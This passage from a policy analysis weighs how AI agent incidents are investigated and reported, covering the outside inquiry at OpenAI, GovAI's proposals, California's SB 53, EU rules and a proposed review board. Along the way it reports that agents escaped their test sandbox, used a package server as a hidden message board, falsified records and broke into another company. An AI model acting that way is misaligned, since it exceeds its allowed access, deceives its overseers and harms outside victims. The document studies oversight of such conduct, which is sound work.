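Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated the investigation's terms in response to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One objected that the team was far too small and that the main model was unavailable. The same commenter thought that using one of the attackers as an analyst would fail completely if AI models were conspiring against people. Others asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model. OpenAI was unlikely to want to send its transcripts to a rival, but it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Even a second reading of a small random sample would have been a useful check.

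Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it, withdraw the free computing or decline to invite the investigators next time, and because it got good publicity from the outside inquiry. This reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader proposed giving investigators access like that of the US transport board, and requiring it by law if developers did not agree.

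One commenter defended the report by pointing out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's own account. The investigators reached their own conclusions and published at least one that was awkward for OpenAI, but they depended on the company for evidence, tools and permission to publish. "Outside investigation with the developer's consent" would be a more accurate label than "independent investigation".

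### What METR had asked for

The day before it agreed to these terms, METR published a proposal for much deeper inquiries, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would keep a systematic record of cases in which agents acted against their intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Outsiders would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 cases in a May report, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

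| What METR wants for a full inquiry | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
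| Retraining without some of the data | Outside the agreed scope |
| An assessment of the planned repairs | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

Searching the training records and retraining the model would help to establish the root cause of the attack. OpenAI reports that training sometimes rewarded its agents for breaking out of their limits. To check this, an outsider could use a model to search the training records, mark every episode in which an agent broke out, and count how often it earned a reward. That would show how common the behaviour was, but not whether it caused the attack. To test the cause, researchers could train a new copy of the model without those episodes and see whether it still broke out (an ablation test). Retraining a large model would be expensive, but testing a smaller one might give a useful indication.

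METR accepts that narrower first inquiries can give the public the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a good example, but nobody has announced the longer inquiry that should follow. The requests cover only the developer's records and staff. A full inquiry into the break-in at Mosswell would also need Mosswell's logs, because the transcript cannot show whose payroll was in a file.

### GovAI's seven proposals

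*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September 2026 by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, makes seven proposals. Two of them would extend mandatory reporting by developers to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have led to harm but did not. The alarm that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June would probably count, and so would Arden's two earlier tests.

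Agents in hacking tests do alarming things all the time because that is their task, and an office that received a report of every such event would have so many that it could easily overlook the one that mattered. A rule might instead require a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, whether or not it does any damage. Such a rule would still have covered the problem at OpenAI in May.

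GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. This proposal would help victims most directly, because neither Hugging Face nor the moderator of the German wiki could ask the developer for evidence until somebody had traced the agents to OpenAI.

Another proposal is to specify which data developers must keep. When OpenAI fixed the security flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, it switched to a new copy of the program and erased all the messages the agents had left on the old one. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. The decision was understandable, because OpenAI did not yet know that an attack on another company would follow. A rule that staff must copy such material before deleting it would take little effort to follow.

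GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan their repairs, and someone would check that they had carried them out and shared the lessons with the rest of the industry. If developers decide which incidents are serious enough, they have a reason to set the threshold high. An outside organisation whose systems an agent has entered could trigger an inquiry without anyone first estimating the damage.

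The remaining proposal is to try out safe harbours, which promise lighter treatment to a company that reports early and candidly. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, a company discloses more when hiding something would hurt it more than publishing it. A safe harbour makes publishing less harmful to the company, but a regulator can reduce only its own penalties, so Arden's lawyers would still worry that Mosswell might sue. If the law also blocked Mosswell's claim for compensation, the victim would bear the loss in order to encourage Arden's candour. A fairer version would leave Mosswell free to sue but reduce any punitive damages if Arden had reported promptly.

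### Below California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers such as OpenAI to report critical safety incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that the law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside a test. OpenAI's agents falsified records and broke into another company, but they did so during a test and nobody was hurt.

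In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that legislators had weakened the law's duty to report hacking so that it applied only when there was physical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

A spokesperson for the emergency office answered that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to have a threshold but a weaker defence of this one, which did not require a report to the state when hundreds of agents broke into another company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has announced an investigation, which may uncover facts that METR and Redwood had agreed not to look for. But his job is to find out whether anyone broke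 the law, so what he publishes may be of limited use to engineers.

A report under the California Legislature's *SB 53* would not have told the public much because, as KQED points out, telling the state is different from publishing. The act lets members of the public report an incident to the emergency office, so Mosswell could send in its own version if the harm was serious enough. But it limits access to the reports and gives Mosswell no right to see or answer what Arden wrote. It also lets the office accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule requires no report to California.

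California requires companies to disclose data breaches. After a break-in like the one at Mosswell, the victim might therefore have had to tell its customers about its security failure, while the developer whose agent broke in had no duty to tell the public anything.

### New York and the European Union

San Francisco Public Press compared New York's RAISE Act with California's law while the act was still a bill. The bill would have required developers to report even incidents that created only a potential for serious harm, and it would have fined repeat offenders up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million per event in California. It would also have let state officials read most passages that a developer had blacked out of its public safety plan. If officials had the same right over incident reports, they could check whether a redaction protected a trade secret.

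The final law may be less strict than that bill. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe New York's and Illinois's frameworks as similar to California's. They explain that such laws rely on developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify it. They also think California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, which did not happen in this case.

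OpenAI notified the European authorities about the attack, according to GovAI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it sets fixed deadlines only for high-risk AI systems. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the most powerful models, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. The European authorities may therefore know more about the attack than other developers trying to prevent a similar one.

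### Federal demands and voluntary schemes

The United States has no general federal AI law. The White House task force demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic's agents filed visa applications, but the part of its demand that became public did not mention private victims.

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover coordination with affected parties, but developers can ignore them without penalty. NIST's plans for further work may also miss cases like the Hugging Face one, in which an AI system attacked another organisation. According to NIST's slides, *AI Incident Response*, the first of two planned projects will update existing cybersecurity advice to deal with attacks on AI systems.

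Developers' own arrangements have a similar gap. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers flaws that could compromise an AI system, unauthorised access to advanced models, and worrying new capabilities. A warning about agents that use a package server as a message board could count as either a flaw or a worrying capability. Hugging Face would not receive the warning, because only the developers share information under the agreement.

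| Rule or arrangement | Status | Who receives the developer's account | What the affected party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law | State emergency office | Can send its own report, but has no right to a copy or a reply |
| RAISE Act | New York law | State authorities | No right to a copy |
| AI Act and code of practice | EU law, with a voluntary code | EU and national authorities | No right to a copy |
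| White House task force | Government demand | Federal government | No stated role |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Each audience separately | Coordination, if the developer follows the advice |
| Developers' sharing agreement | Voluntary | Other developers | Nothing |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Private agreement | The public, after OpenAI's review | The published report |

None of these arrangements gives the affected party a right to comment on the developer's account before it is final. Legislators could easily add one by requiring a developer that reports an intrusion to a regulator to send the victim the passages about the victim's systems. The regulator could then file the victim's response with the report. This would not require a new agency, and the rest of the report could stay confidential.

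### A board for AI accidents

Some people want the government to investigate AI incidents without waiting for an invitation, as CSET's proposed agency would. On 8 September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency because AI agents kept breaking out. In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

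A board with legal powers could have asked OpenAI's staff why they let the test continue in June, obtained the exact prompt, and compared the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs, without worrying about whether developers would invite it to investigate again.

One argument against such a board is that developers might be less willing to look for incidents if every discovery led to a compulsory inquiry. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records, and the two victims it had contacted had noticed nothing. GovAI's safe harbours would reduce this risk, as would a duty to search at regular intervals. A board could also reserve full inquiries for a few serious cases and accept the developer's own report in the others.

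A board would also have difficulty with cost and expertise. If an inquiry into each of METR's 44 cases used as much computing as the one at OpenAI, the computing would cost about $17.6 million, excluding staff pay, though most of those cases were presumably much smaller. The board would also need people who understand how developers train their models, and most such people work for developers. The transport board has the same problem and solves it by borrowing company engineers under supervision, and an AI board would probably have to do the same.

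Ro Khanna, a California congressman who had opposed Wiener's first bill, would rather regulate how companies train their models. He blames the attack on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and told Mission Local that a federal AI safety institute should oversee it. But regulators would need good investigations to know which training practices to restrict. So far, the main public evidence for his view is OpenAI's own finding about rewards for breaking out.

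Separate boards in each state would bring further complications. When California passed two laws on AI auditing in September, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One law sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other requires a register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits. These auditors will check whether companies have the controls state law requires, which is different from finding out why an agent attacked somebody. The register could still become a list of people qualified to investigate incidents.

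In recommendations of 18 November, which are not yet law, California's government went further and proposed wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Continuous outside testing would also make a later investigation easier. METR and Redwood spent much of their first two visits finding out how OpenAI had put its data together, and a tester who already knew the company's records could have started on the incident.

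A board also needs protection from the government that creates it. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such protection, and a government department dismissed its members. It also had no power to compel evidence. If Congress creates a successor by statute, it can give the members fixed terms and the power to demand records, including those of the company the agent attacked.
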